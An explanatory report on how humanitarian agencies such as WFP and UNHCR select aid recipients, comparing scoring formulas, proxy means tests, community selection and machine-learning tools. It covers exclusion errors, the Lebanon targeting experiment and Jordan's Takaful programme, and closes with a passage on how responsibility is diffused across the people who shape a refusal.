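# AI in decisions about who receives humanitarian aid: named decision owners and the right to appeal

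## How is it decided who receives humanitarian aid, and where does AI enter?

Humanitarian aid is the food, cash, shelter, medical care and protection that aid organisations give to people who cannot meet their basic needs because of war, disaster or displacement. The largest humanitarian organisation is the World Food Programme (WFP), a United Nations agency that hands out food and cash. UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, registers refugees and gives them cash, shelter and legal help. The two agencies often work together to select refugee households for aid. There is rarely enough aid for everyone who needs it, so someone has to decide who receives it.

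An eligibility decision determines whether a particular person or household will receive a service, or will receive more or less of it. A decision that refuses, reduces or ends assistance is an adverse decision. Staff often make these decisions with an eligibility tool, which can be any formula, statistical model or AI system whose output they use. Many of these tools are lists of criteria or points scores that a clerk could work through by hand. AI in the narrower sense means systems that learn patterns from data, including the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. UNHCR and WFP publications suggest that these systems are mostly used for supporting tasks, such as checking records or answering questions, rather than for deciding whether a household qualifies.

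### Targeting, prioritization and the money

A household's place on a distribution list depends on two choices, targeting and prioritization. Targeting means selecting the people a programme is meant to assist. Prioritization means choosing among people the agency already knows to be in need, because there is not enough money for all of them. A family left out through prioritization gets a harsher message than one left out through targeting, because it learns that its need is real but the budget is too small, rather than that the programme was never for people in its position.

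WFP's rules make this distinction. The Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), a Berlin think tank, followed it when evaluating how WFP selected people between 2019 and 2025. WFP (2026) presented the results to its Executive Board early in the year. GPPi's *Who Gets Aid in a Resource-Constrained Environment* (2026) draws on 301 interviews, consultations with 423 people in affected communities, case studies in seven countries and a survey that 91 employees answered.

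Prioritization used to matter less than targeting, but funding cuts have changed that. The *Global Humanitarian Overview 2026* (2025), from the UN's humanitarian coordination office (OCHA), counted 239 million people in need. It targeted 135 million of them, at a cost of $33 billion, and prioritized 87 million, at $23 billion. That left about 104 million people in need outside the plans, and another 48 million inside the plans but outside the group that donors might realistically pay to help.

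The term "hyper-prioritization" dates from June 2025, when the UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator told agencies to concentrate on the most acute, life-threatening needs. Concern Worldwide US, a charity, calculated that this meant focusing on 114.4 million people, or 38.3 percent of those in need. OCHA acknowledges that the 2026 plans build on the same exercise. WFP uses the term for countries where it assists only the most vulnerable of the people who are short of food.

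Who receives humanitarian aid depends mostly on funding. According to ALNAP's *The funding story of 2025* (2025), UN-coordinated plans looked set to end that year with less than half of what they had received in 2022, roughly the 2016 level after inflation. UNHCR asked for $8.5 billion for 2026 and had raised $2.9 billion by November, according to Arab News' *UN refugee agency seeks $7.1 billion in 2027* (2026); its workforce has dropped from nearly 20,000 to under 12,000 since 2024. WFP plans to reach fewer people in 2027 than it aimed to reach in 2026. Its 2027 target is 91 million, according to *World Food Programme Sets Out 2027 Plan to Assist 91 Million People* (2026). Its 2026 target was 103 million according to a WFP text republished by allAfrica (2026), but 110 million according to Arab News' *UN cuts food aid target despite looming hunger crisis* (2026). The 2027 target is about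 a third of the 266 million people whom the same Arab News report describes as acutely hungry.

Until recently, WFP dealt with shortfalls mostly by giving people less aid or giving it for a shorter time. The evaluators found the resulting assistance inadequate. Over 90 percent of WFP's general food rations did not meet nutritional needs in 2023, and 80 percent still did not in 2024. WFP's strategy for 2026 to 2029 is to reach fewer people with better assistance. That may well be the right decision, but it means WFP will handle more of the shortfall by refusing some households aid rather than by reducing everyone's rations, so the method of selection matters more than it did.

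### From registration to distribution

WFP chooses which areas to help before it assesses individual families. It commonly works in areas at phase 3 or above on the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, a five-phase scale on which 3 means crisis, 4 emergency and 5 catastrophe. When money is very short, it may help only areas in phases 4 and 5. Because the scale gives one grade to a whole area, a very hungry family in a milder district can miss out without ever being assessed. WFP's country offices usually also consider other local information to reduce this problem.

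The next step is registration, when staff interview the family and record who its members are, their ages, and any disability, illness or other specific need. Any mistake the interviewer makes carries over into every later step. UNHCR (2025) says it interviews and registers about 100,000 refugees a month; it keeps their records in a database called proGres. Nhando (2026), in *Uncovering the Humanitarian and Nonprofit Sector's AI Governance Crisis*, puts UNHCR's registered population at over 19 million people and WFP's records at more than 31 million, across 59 countries.

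The agency then assesses need. It surveys households, asks communities which kinds of household are worst off, and uses the answers to set the criteria. A family may have no part in the assessment. In some programmes someone visits every home, but in others staff apply the criteria to registration data they already hold, and the family finds out about the selection afterwards.

After scoring or selection, a cut-off divides those who receive full assistance from those who receive less or none. The cut-off is supposed to reflect need, but the budget strongly influences it from an early stage. The evaluators found that during the first geographic sorting, WFP often sets the number of people it will assist, and that once it has bought food and signed contracts with partner organisations on that basis, it has every incentive not to change the number.

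Finally, the agency tells each family the result, and families that qualify collect food or cash at a distribution. UNHCR and WFP's *Technical Brief on UNHCR-WFP Joint Appeals Processes* (2024) describes four operations in enough detail to compare them.

| Operation | How households were sorted | How they learned the result | Criteria made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda, 2022–23 | Weighted index, applied to registration data | Text message, anonymised lists posted in the settlements | In summary |
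| Rwanda, since 2021 | Categorical criteria, applied to registration data | Text message | In full |
| Niger, 2023 | Community committees using set criteria, with checks by the agencies | From the committees | In full |
| Mauritania, 2022 | Weighted index, applied to census data | Home visits | In summary |

Only the two operations that used a weighted index withheld the details, and both cited fear of fraud and the complexity of the method. Withholding such details seems to be common practice. "We rarely share the actual formula for calculating eligibility," the practitioner Negar Ghobadi wrote in *Q&A responses* from PHAP, a professional association of aid workers. But she added that agencies do need to be open about what drives vulnerability, because communities have to confirm that it fits their situation.

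### The methods of selection

The least selective method is to assist everybody in an area, or everybody with a certain status, such as registered refugees. It is quick and leaves out few people in need, but it is expensive.

Categorical criteria narrow the group by listing traits. In Rwanda these included single-headed households with children under five, households with a disabled or chronically ill member, and the dependency ratio, which compares the members who cannot work with those who can. Staff also considered working capacity. Anyone can check whether a family fits such a list, but the categories are coarse. The WFP evaluators found that country offices sometimes treated traits such as "headed by a woman" as a sign of need without checking them against data on food or poverty.

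With a weighted score, the agency turns the traits into points, adds them up and ranks households by the total. Uganda's index drew on age and gender, dependency, disability, serious medical conditions and capacity to earn a living. Mauritania's covered five dimensions: food access, education, dependency, health and specific needs, and working capacity. Ranking is practical when funds fall because the agency can move the threshold without redoing the assessment.

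A proxy means test is a formula that estimates a household's poverty from observable traits such as its size, housing and possessions. A means test proper would look at income, but few refugees have payslips. So surveyors measure the spending of a sample of households in detail, and an analyst then finds the weights that best predict that spending from traits which are easy to see. In its simplest form the result is an equation,

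predicted spending = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

where each x is a trait (the number of members, say, or whether the roof is metal) and each b is the weight that the survey data gave it. Staff can then work out a predicted figure for every registered household, including all those whose spending nobody measured, and assistance goes to households whose figure falls below the cut-off. WFP, UNHCR and the World Bank built a test of this kind together in Jordan. The prediction is an average: two families with the same traits get the same figure even if one of them has just lost its only wage.

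In community selection, local people choose. The committees in Niger sorted households using criteria that the agencies had drawn up from data and community feedback, and WFP, UNHCR and their partners then verified the lists. According to the evaluators, this is still the most common method in WFP's work. People tend to accept its results more readily. But where partner organisations had little support, the evaluators found consultations without safeguards against social bias or against local elites steering aid to people close to them, and women and other excluded groups sometimes had no real say in the outcome. Some programmes mix the methods. In Haiti, WFP started with a government social registry and had communities validate it.

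Machine learning does the same job as a proxy means test, with fewer instructions from the analyst. The analyst gives an algorithm a set of households whose poverty is known, along with a large amount of other data about them, which could include phone records or satellite images of their neighbourhood. The algorithm searches for the combination of these data that best predicts poverty, and the analyst applies the resulting model to everyone else. The WFP evaluators single out three recent data-driven and hybrid approaches: the Jordanian test, the Haitian registry and a set of vulnerability scorecards in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They do not describe any of these as machine learning.

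Numerical tools differ in where their weights come from, which matters to anyone who wants to challenge a result, though people tend to call them all "algorithms". In a legislated formula, people chose the weights and wrote them down in a law or project document. If a disability counts for three points and a child for two, one can ask who decided that and why. In a statistical model such as a proxy means test, people choose the traits and the shape of the equation, but the weights come from survey data. Asking why a metal roof counts against a family then leads to questions about the survey, such as how old it is and which households were in it. In a learned model, the algorithm sets the weights and most of the structure too. Staff may be unable to say how much any one trait counted, and retraining the model on new data can change a family's result when nothing about the family has changed.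 The border between statistical and learned models is blurry, since analysts often let software pick the variables for an ordinary regression.

### Two invented households

A household in need can fail to qualify for aid under a scoring formula. Suppose a programme gives a household 3 points for having a single head, 2 for each child under five and 3 for a recorded disability, and subtracts 2 for each adult able to work. A household needs at least 6 points to qualify.

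Household A has a single head who is able to work and two children under five. One member has a disability, but nobody recorded it at registration. The household's score is 3 + 2 + 2 − 2 = 5, one point too low to qualify, so the programme refuses it. If the disability had been recorded, the score would have been 8.

Household B has two adults able to work and one child under five, so its score is 2 − 2 − 2 = −2. It is also deep in debt and cannot buy enough food, but the score has no item for debt.

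Both are exclusion errors, meaning that a household in need is left out. The opposite is an inclusion error, in which a household that is not in need receives assistance. For example, a single parent who is able to work and has three children under five would score 7 here and qualify, even with a brother abroad who sends plenty of money every month. UNHCR's *Robustness and Sensitivity analysis* treats exclusion errors as false negatives and inclusion errors as false positives. The same guidance warns that a method with many exclusion errors leads to many appeals, which require staff to handle them.

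The errors have different causes, though. A's is an implementation exclusion error, because the household meets the criteria but staff applied them wrongly. The appeals checklist *UNHCR-WFP Joint Appeals Processes for Targeted Assistance* gives outdated, inaccurate or missing registration data as the typical reason. B's is a design exclusion error, because the facts on file and the arithmetic are correct but the criteria do not cover B's kind of hardship. A design error tends to recur because it excludes everyone in the same position; WFP guidance refers to the systematic exclusion of the wrong groups from the outset.

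A and B also need different remedies. One phone call and a corrected record would put A on the list. Nothing B could prove about itself would help under the existing formula. Even if the formula added an item for debt, that item would have to be worth 8 points, more than twice the weight of a disability, to bring B up to the threshold. B needs either different criteria or someone with the authority to override the score. An appeal is a request to review a particular eligibility decision and change it if it was wrong, so it works much more easily for A. In all four operations in the table above, the appeals process concentrated on cases like A's.

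A correct score can also become outdated, because a family that was coping in March may no longer be coping in September. UNHCR (2024) lists changes in a household's vulnerability alongside the two kinds of exclusion error in its training slides on appeals.

If donors cut the budget and the programme raises its threshold from 6 to 9, Household A is excluded again, even though its disability is now properly recorded and it has 8 points. This is a design exclusion error, because the threshold, rather than a faulty record, excludes the household. A would count as correctly refused if errors were measured against the programme's own criteria, but not if they were measured against need. WFP does not systematically collect data on either kind of error, so it could not settle the matter from its own figures.

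### Where AI enters

UNHCR's AI strategy of August 2025 is the best public list of what a large aid agency wants from AI, and it shows how many uses of AI can affect access to aid without formally deciding anything. One planned tool will look for bottlenecks and delays in the agency's procedures for determining who is a refugee. UNHCR stresses that the tool is "not aimed at automating eligibility decisions", which here means decisions about refugee status, not aid. The strategy lists uses that already exist alongside ones that do not, and UNHCR's documents are inconsistent about which are which, so each use needs to be checked separately.

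Flagging possible duplicates and fraud is the use of AI closest to deciding who is on the distribution list. UNHCR states that it "is using" AI to find anomalies in registration, beneficiary and resettlement data, partly to catch refugees who misrepresent their circumstances, although in the heading above that passage it says it is still "designing and developing" its uses. Such a model flags records that look unusual or too similar to each other, such as two families whose members have the same names and ages. A flag is not a refusal, but a family may have to wait while someone checks it. If a household without food misses a distribution while it waits, the delay amounts to a decision against it, even though nobody made one. UNHCR does not say in this passage what happens to the family's aid during the check. WFP does less of this checking than one might expect, because its offices do not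 use digital registration consistently and its systems are poorly connected.

Identity checks work similarly. If software at a distribution point fails to match a woman's face or fingerprint with her record, she may go home without aid even though she is on the list. Nhando counts 15.8 million facial photographs in UNHCR's registration data, but this figure does not show how many of them any software compares. In Undark's *How AI May Reshape Humanitarian Decisions About Refugees*, the researcher Mona Hedaya writes that the systems that verify identity and assess need are beginning to use AI, but she does not name an aid agency whose identity checks have changed in this way. She also notes that the Vulnerability Assessment Framework, which agencies in Jordan have long used to compare refugee households, is not an AI tool.

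AI summaries of cases are at the pilot stage, and the evidence on them comes from a government. The British Home Office has tested tools that condense asylum interviews and find relevant policy for caseworkers. Both saved staff time, but some summaries were inaccurate or incomplete. According to a legal opinion commissioned by the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, parts of the government's use of AI in these cases are likely to be unlawful. Incomplete summaries would pose the same danger in food aid. If a summary drops the one sentence in which a mother mentions her son's disability, her household ends up in the same position as household A, and the caseworker who reads the summary has no reason to suspect the omission.

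UNHCR is interested in using AI to transcribe interviews, the step before summarizing them. It conducts 25,000 refugee-status interviews a year, averaging three hours each, and estimates that automatic transcripts could save up to 25,000 hours. In Iraq, it was building a model for Sorani Kurdish, a language with little training data. A good transcript would strengthen an applicant's position because it preserves what she said.

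The boldest announcements have been about chatbots. UNHCR's Digital Gateway would let refugees register for services such as cash assistance and make appointments, with a language model to guide them. UNHCR says on a web page about its AI work that it "is deploying" AI tools to support the Gateway. However, its July 2026 explainer (UNHCR, 2026) describes the Gateway as a product in development and AI on its Help websites as "the next phase". Because the explainer is more specific, it seems safer to treat both the Gateway and the AI on the Help websites as plans. According to press reports that Hedaya cites, the International Rescue Committee, a large aid charity, has tested chatbots on Signpost, its information service for displaced people, and passes complex or sensitive questions to staff. More recently, the charity's *How the IRC is using AI to reach more people in crisis* (2026) reported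 that it had 20 projects with AI.

A chatbot can keep people from aid by giving them wrong information. If a father reads in a chatbot's answer that registration has closed when it is still open, he will not apply. No agency has refused him, so he is not included in any count of refusals and has no decision to appeal.

A model could also rank incoming appeals by urgency or likelihood of success, and a case near the bottom might then wait until the food has run out. UNHCR's strategy lists no such use. The closest use it lists is a tool for analysing interviews and focus groups with refugees. Because the tool works on anonymised text, UNHCR could use its findings to improve a programme but not to reopen anyone's case.

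The AI tools that UNHCR was most clearly using by mid-2026 are further removed from decisions about individual households. SHAPE, an internal assistant that searches and summarises documents, helped staff draft the agency's 2026–2029 strategy for Bangladesh, and people double-checked its output. Another tool, the Risk Management Assistant, flags risks in tasks such as choosing partners to distribute cash. It is less clear whether UNHCR was already using AI for forecasting. Its press release of 3 July, *AI can help protect forcibly displaced* (2026), lists displacement forecasts among the agency's current uses of AI and advanced analytics, but the explainer published six days later describes an early warning system as a future project. Strategies and forecasts do affect who receives aid, because they steer money and supplies to some places rather than others, but no family could identify when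 this affected them.

### Adoption from below

Aid agencies have a motive to automate the selection of recipients. According to WFP evaluators, selection costs more when an agency looks for the most vulnerable households than when it goes by status alone. The capacity for this work is also shrinking. WFP expected to abolish several posts for targeting advisers in 2026 and to phase out the hub it runs with UNHCR to support joint targeting. *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model*, published by the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative, calls AI "the technology of humanitarian austerity". The cuts may also be reducing the information that any tool would need. Heilprin (2026), in *Aid cuts erode humanitarian data as U.N. seeks $8B*, reported that assessments and monitoring systems were at risk while organisations were struggling to identify the people most in need. The measured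 decline is modest so far. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *The State of Open Humanitarian Data 2026* (2026) estimates that 68 percent of the crisis data it tracks is available and up to date, down from 74 percent a year earlier. These data cover whole crises and are only weak evidence about the state of household records.

Humanitarian staff have adopted AI faster than their organisations have. The best figures come from a January 2026 survey, the Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026), which drew 1,729 responses from more than 120 countries. Of the respondents, 95.3 percent had used AI for work and 75 percent used it daily or weekly. Only 23.3 percent said their organisation had a formal AI policy, and 9 percent said AI was widely integrated there. Most of this use involved commercial products such as ChatGPT and Copilot. Almost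 30 percent were using AI agents, which take actions on a user's behalf.

Respondents volunteered for the survey, and people who like AI are probably more willing to answer questions about it, so the 95 percent figure should not be applied to all aid workers. The survey does not show that staff use these tools to choose which households receive aid. The leading uses were writing, research, summarising and translation, and fewer than one in ten respondents used AI for the more technical group of tasks that includes machine learning, forecasting and satellite imagery. Over half believed that AI had led to better decisions, but that belief does not show that decisions improved.

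Still, ordinary office use of AI can become part of a decision about a family. The clearest case again comes from a state service. In Victoria, Australia, a child protection worker used ChatGPT to help draft a report for the Children's Court. Nhando recounts that the report contained inaccurate information that played down the risks to the child. Investigators found that the worker might have used the tool in as many as 100 cases within a year. No one had procured or approved a system for assessing children. Nhando argues more broadly that AI also arrives through suppliers' software updates and partner organisations, so an agency may be unable to list the tools its staff rely on.

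The same survey suggests that the gap between AI use and policy in humanitarian work is widest in local organisations. They had the highest rate of daily AI use, but only 13 percent of their respondents reported a policy, compared with 39 percent in UN agencies. WFP depends on partner organisations, many of them local, to carry out its household selection, and its evaluators found that some of these partners worked with little supervision. Nobody seems to have checked whether the staff who draw up or verify the lists use chatbots to do it.

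## How often do eligibility tools leave out people in need?

In studies that measured or simulated exclusion errors, selection methods often left out between a third and two-thirds of the people they were supposed to find. Most of these figures come from state welfare programmes rather than humanitarian aid. They are also hard to compare because they depend on how researchers define need and how many people the budget can cover.

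### Errors and shortages

The exclusion error rate is a share of the households in need, and the inclusion error rate a share of the households assisted.

In a hypothetical district of 10,000 households, 4,000 are in need and an agency has funds to assist 4,000. If its tool misses 30 percent of the households in need, 1,200 of them go without aid. The agency still has 4,000 places to fill, so it assists 1,200 households that are not in need, and the inclusion error rate is also 30 percent. A lottery would reach only about 1,600 of the households in need and miss about 2,400, or 60 percent.

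If funding falls to 2,000 places, even a perfect tool leaves out 2,000 of the 4,000 households in need. This 50 percent exclusion rate comes from a shortage of funds rather than an error, so improving the tool would not help those households.

Most programmes that are short of money have some of both. Let N be the number of households in need, B the number of places (no larger than N) and H the number of assisted households that really are in need. Then

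N − H = (N − B) + (B − H)

The left side counts every household in need that goes without aid. N − B is the shortage, and B − H is the error, the number of places that went to households not in need. If the agency fills its 2,000 places with 1,700 households in need and 300 others, then 2,300 households in need go without, 2,000 because of the shortage and 300 because of the error. A reader who sees only the overall exclusion rate, 57.5 percent, could blame the tool for a problem that comes mostly from the budget.

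This arithmetic treats all need alike, which is a serious weakness when money is short. An agency with 2,000 places wants to find the worst-off half of the 4,000. If it picks a family that skips a few meals over one that goes whole days without eating, neither error rate changes, because both families are in need.

The measured error rate depends just as much on how need is defined. One programme may count a household as in need if it spends too little, while another looks at what the household eats. A family that sold its fridge to buy food could count as well fed this week, so refusing it aid would be correct if need is judged by diet but an error by another benchmark.

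### The experiment in Lebanon

WFP compared four selection methods in Lebanon between January 2024 and February 2025 (Baliki, Cruz and colleagues, *Targeting Humanitarian Aid in Crisis*, May 2026). It had been giving monthly food parcels to Lebanese households since the country's economic collapse, and in the round the evaluators studied, it had to cut the programme from 58,501 households to 25,160, or 43 percent of them. WFP chose 25,160 because it estimated that about 43 percent of the households consumed less than a minimum basket of goods worth $71 per person a month. By its own estimate, the number of places roughly matched the number of households in need, as in the first version of the invented district.

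The evaluators divided the households at random into four groups of about 14,600. They applied a different method to each group and kept the 43 percent that came out as most vulnerable. Three of the methods were proxy means tests, each predicting something different:

- spending per person;
- the Food Consumption Score, which reflects how often a household ate each of nine food groups in the past week;
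- CARI, a WFP index that combines spending, food consumption and the use of harmful ways of coping, such as taking children out of school.

To build these tests, the evaluators fitted models to a national survey of about 3,600 households and applied them to WFP's own census of the people it assisted. LASSO, a type of regression that discards weak predictors, was more accurate on households it had not been fitted to than a random forest, a flexible machine-learning method. The survey data did not cover three governorates where security was poor, so the predictions for families there relied on patterns from the rest of the country.

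The fourth method was a categorical score. The evaluators asked 28 experts on food security and aid in Lebanon to rank the criteria they considered most important, then converted the rankings into points. Having no income added 27 points to a household's score, being headed by a single parent added 23.4, and owning a car subtracted 27. Owning a car therefore cancelled out having no income. The two were equal because the evaluators had rescaled the points, as the experts gave far more weight to reasons for including a household than to reasons for leaving one out.

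The evaluators had census data on every household, so they could work out what each method would have decided for it. All four methods would have kept the same 13 percent of households and dropped the same 26 percent. For the other 61 percent, whether the parcels continued depended on which method the household got. The published counts also show how often each pair of methods agreed.

| Pair of methods | Share of households kept by one that the other would also keep |
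|---|---|
| Spending test and CARI test | 80% |
| Food consumption test and CARI test | 76% |
| Spending test and food consumption test | 66% |
| Food consumption test and experts' score | 53% |
| CARI test and experts' score | 50% |
| Spending test and experts' score | 44% |
| Any of the four and a lottery | 43% |

The spending test and the experts' score agreed barely more often than two random selections would have. They also tended to select different kinds of household. Women headed 53 percent of the households selected with the experts' score, compared with 25 to 32 percent of those selected with the proxy means tests. Unemployed people headed 61 percent of the households selected with the experts' score, compared with 28 to 36 percent under the tests.

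It is harder to establish which method was right, because the census had not recorded spending or food consumption. The evaluators relied on indirect signs, most of which counted against the experts' score. Of the households dropped under that score, 38 percent had below-median possessions, compared with 30 percent under the proxy means tests. But the methods themselves take possessions into account, so possessions are not an independent measure of need. Dropped households were also more likely to appeal under the experts' score (56 percent) than under the spending test (50 percent) or the food consumption test (52 percent). However, half of the households that no method would have kept also appealed, so an appeal is at best a rough sign of need.

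In a survey in May and June 2024, households that had kept their parcels under the proxy means tests were relying more on skipped meals, smaller portions and similar measures than households that had lost them. This suggests that the tests had kept the worse-off families. The survey found no such pattern under the experts' score. But by then the households that kept their parcels had been eating WFP food for months and the others had not, and the evaluators acknowledge that the experts' score may simply have picked families whom the food helped more.

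The evaluators found no consistent differences between the four groups, on average, in food consumption, food spending, coping or mental health. The choice of method may still have mattered. Each group received parcels for the same number of households, so a better method could only move parcels from one family to another, which would barely change the group's average.

A programme could also aim for the largest total benefit rather than the greatest need. In a study that Baliki and colleagues review, Haushofer and colleagues compared a standard test of deprivation with a model that predicted who would gain most from a programme. Using the model increased the programme's impact but may have left out some of the most vulnerable people, who would count as exclusion errors if the aim were to reach those in greatest need.

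### The cost of being dropped

The random assignment also let the evaluators measure how losing aid affected households. They compared families that had the same results under all four methods but were treated differently because they were in different groups.

About six months after the cut, households that lost their parcels were spending $13.42 more a month on food than households that kept them. This extra spending, most of it on credit, replaced only about 40 percent of a parcel's market value. The households that lost parcels also ate fewer pulses and were less satisfied with life. They scored 4 percent worse on an index of harmful food-related coping, and the gap grew to 9 percent after a year. The 9 percent figure probably understates the damage, because 74 percent of the households assigned to lose their parcels had received emergency cash after the war with Israel escalated in late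 2024.

WFP told 960 of the households it was dropping when their parcels would stop, and gave them parcels for six more months. After the parcels stopped, these households were no better off than those that had received almost no warning. The evaluators think the 960 households had too little to save or store.

### Would combining methods help?

Dunsch, in *Targeting Humanitarian Aid in Crisis*, a web summary of the evaluation, writes that combining methods leads to the selection of more vulnerable households. This claim is stronger than the evidence, because none of the experiment's four groups used a combined method. The evaluators inferred the benefit from what happened to households that lost their parcels.

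Among dropped households, 62 percent of those that all three other methods would have kept appealed, compared with 50 percent of those that no other method would have kept. The effects of the cut are more persuasive evidence. Households that only one method had marked as vulnerable spent more on food after losing their parcels. Households that three methods had marked did not significantly increase their food spending in the first months, and their diets and coping tended to suffer more.

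The appeals data are less convincing on a closer look. In the second survey, 47 percent of households that no method would have kept had appealed, compared with 59 percent of those that one method would have kept and 61 percent of those that two or three would have kept. Once one method had marked a household as vulnerable, the appeal rate was almost no higher when other methods agreed.

Counting each method as a vote is also a problem because three of the four were proxy means tests built from the same survey and list of traits, so they tended to agree. All three tests, but not the experts' score, would have kept 7,753 households. The experts' score alone would have kept 8,219. A rule that favoured households with three votes would almost automatically match the tests' results, and many of the households that the experts worried about would lose out.

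Still, such a rule would make the decision easier. At least three methods selected each of 20,080 households, which would have left 5,080 places to fill from the 9,535 households that two methods selected. Staff could have concentrated their checks on those 9,535. WFP has begun to pilot combined methods in new programmes in Lebanon. A trial comparing them directly with a single method would provide stronger evidence than is now available.

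### Proxy means tests and phone data

Actual error rates are available mainly for state programmes. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026), a preprint that proposes its own allocation model, cites a review by Kidd and Athias of 42 poverty-targeted schemes in 25 countries. None had an exclusion error below 44 percent. How much of this error came from the selection methods depends on how many places each scheme had, since a scheme with money for half of the poor would miss at least half of them even with a perfect tool.

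The best-known trial of phone data took place in Togo, where the government's Novissi programme sent people cash. The programme aimed to reach the poorest 29 percent, using a model that ranked people by patterns in their mobile-phone records. According to Nowak's summary of the trial, the exclusion error in rural areas was 53 percent, meaning that 47 percent of the target group were selected. Of the people selected, 47 percent belonged to the target group. The two figures match, as in the invented district, because the programme had about as many places as there were people in the target group.

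The alternatives available to Togo were no better than the phone model, which had an error of 53 percent. Choosing people by where they lived would have left out 55 to 67 percent, and a lottery with places for 29 percent would have left out 71 percent. A well-calibrated proxy means test would have left out only about 37 percent, but Togo had no comprehensive register of households to apply it to. In a simulation of the whole country, the phone model's error was 50 percent.

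The case for phone data is therefore strongest where an agency has no usable household records and no time to collect them. Where good records exist, the proxy means test is the better choice, based on the Togo figures. Cost can change that choice, because phone records already exist while a proxy means test needs a survey and a register. Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues assessed the cost-effectiveness of the two approaches at national scale in 2025. Phone data also have their own design exclusion error, because a model cannot rank a family that has no phone.

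### Are people better at choosing?

Communities also make errors when they select recipients. Baliki and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that proxy means tests identify vulnerable households slightly more precisely than categorical criteria or community selection do, but that this makes no significant difference to a programme's overall impact. A slight gain in precision may matter little if people in the area regard the result as arbitrary. Nowak describes community selection as trading accuracy for legitimacy.

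People also have biases that a formula need not have. Nowak cites a meta-analysis in which people favoured members of their own group by about a third of a standard deviation. The experiments were not about food aid, but they make the WFP evaluators' concern about committees without safeguards more plausible. The evaluators also found that how well staff and partners carry out a method often matters more than which method they choose.

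There is much less evidence on caseworkers. The comparisons that Baliki and colleagues summarise are between formulas, categories and communities, and they give no error rate for caseworkers who decide each case individually. The Lebanese experts' score is only a loose substitute, because it tested whether professionals could write good general rules, and none of the 28 experts met the families. A caseworker on a home visit might notice the debt that Household B's score left out, or might be swayed by a family that tells its story well. The evidence does not show whether replacing a formula with caseworkers would reduce or increase exclusion errors.

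### Takaful in Jordan

The dispute over Takaful shows how a programme can reach many poor people and still leave out others because of its formula. Jordan's National Aid Fund, a government agency, runs Takaful, a cash programme, with support from the World Bank. Takaful is state welfare rather than humanitarian aid, and is separate from the proxy means test that WFP, UNHCR and the World Bank built in Jordan.

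Human Rights Watch, an international campaign group, published an investigation of Takaful in June 2023. According to a Thomson Reuters Foundation article in The Star, the group found that many people went without support because their hardship did not fit the algorithm's model of poverty. Amos Toh, a researcher at the group, objected that such tools assess a household at a single moment, while hardship comes and goes.

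The programme's formula calculates aid from the number of Jordanians in a household. Maysa, an unemployed mother interviewed for the article, has five children who are not citizens, because their father is Egyptian and Jordanian women cannot pass on their nationality. She believes Takaful rejected her because it treated her as a single person. If she is right, the refusal was a design exclusion error, and her record may have been accurate.

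Jordan's government did not respond to the reporters' request for comment. The World Bank replied that no targeting method is perfect, that it takes apparent cases of unfair decisions very seriously and that robust procedures exist for handling them. It also credited Takaful with reducing poverty by 1.4 percent and inequality by 0.7 percent between 2019 and 2021, and said the programme reached 220,000 people in 2023. A programme can achieve these results and still miss many of the poor, and neither side gave an exclusion error rate in the article.

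The more basic disagreement is about whether to select recipients at all. Aya Majzoub of Amnesty International argued for universal social protection, saying that targeting is costly and leaves less money for the people it is meant to help. Sikandra Kurdi, whose institute the World Bank had hired to assess its anti-poverty programmes, considered a proxy means test a fair choice for a country that cannot afford to cover everyone. Most humanitarian agencies cannot afford to either, so Kurdi's argument is more relevant to them, but it supports selection in general more than any particular formula. Takaful survived the criticism, at least at first. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024), a study of 40 algorithms that people had campaigned against, listed it among those still in use.

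### What WFP does not measure

An agency can find inclusion errors by surveying the people it assists, but to find exclusion errors it has to survey people it has turned away or never assessed. WFP's regular surveys in Lebanon, for example, covered households that were receiving parcels, so families the programme had left out could not be in the sample.

Of the seven countries in WFP's 2026 evaluation, only Jordan had a monitoring system that compared food insecurity among samples of people with and without assistance. In Haiti, WFP measured perceptions by asking people whether they thought the right households had been included. Surveys in the other countries had some general questions about selection, such as whether people in Nigeria knew the criteria, but WFP had not designed the questions or the samples to estimate selection errors.

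The evaluators concluded that WFP's methods were largely appropriate and reached people who were short of food. They could not say how many people in need the methods had missed, because WFP does not collect the data systematically. Earlier audits and reviews had pointed out the same gap.

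## How is responsibility lost when a system produces the decision?

Many people shape an eligibility decision before a family hears the result. Responsibility is lost when none of them can both explain the decision and change it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people often confuse responsibility with liability, which is mostly about who has to pay for harm. A lawsuit might take years to settle who was liable and still not get food to a family that has just lost its ration. Answerability, which means that someone has to account for what happened, is more useful to that family.

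### Tracing one refusal

Household A, the first of the two invented families, scored 5 points when it needed 6 because nobody had recorded one member's disability. Suppose the clerk left the disability box blank and the software treats a blank as "no disability". At least six parties then contributed to the refusal. Their powers differ between programmes, but the division below is plausible.

| Who | What they control | What they know | What they can change |
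|---|---|---|---|
| Donor | The budget and any conditions on it | Totals and reports, no individual families | The number of places, usually at the next round of funding |
| Analyst, with the manager who approves the work | The traits, the weights and the cut-off | The survey data, and the error rates if anyone measured them | The formula, for everybody at once |
| Vendor | The software, its default settings and its updates | How the program handles missing or conflicting data | The code |
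| Registration clerk | What goes into the record | What the family said on one day | The entry, while the clerk still has access to it |
| Partner organisation | Home visits and checks on the list | Local circumstances | Individual records, if the agency accepts the correction |
| Help-desk worker | How the family hears the result | The family's own account, and whatever the screen shows | Often nothing, beyond passing on a complaint |

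The people who know the most about the family have the least power over how the system assesses it. The help-desk worker may meet the person whose disability is missing from the record, but she cannot edit the record or the formula. The analyst, who has never met the family, could rewrite the formula in an afternoon.

Household A would have had 8 points if the clerk had ticked the box. It would have had 6 if the analyst had subtracted one point rather than two for an adult able to work. With a larger grant, the agency could have lowered the threshold to 5. If the vendor's software had refused to save a form with a blank box, the clerk would have had to ask. Any one of these changes would have put the family on the list, so each contributor can truthfully say that somebody else could have prevented the refusal.

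Household B, which was deep in debt but scored −2, is a harder case because its record contains no errors to correct. Anyone looking for the person who made a mistake will probably give up before reaching the analyst who left debt out of the formula and the manager who approved it.

### Why nobody seems responsible

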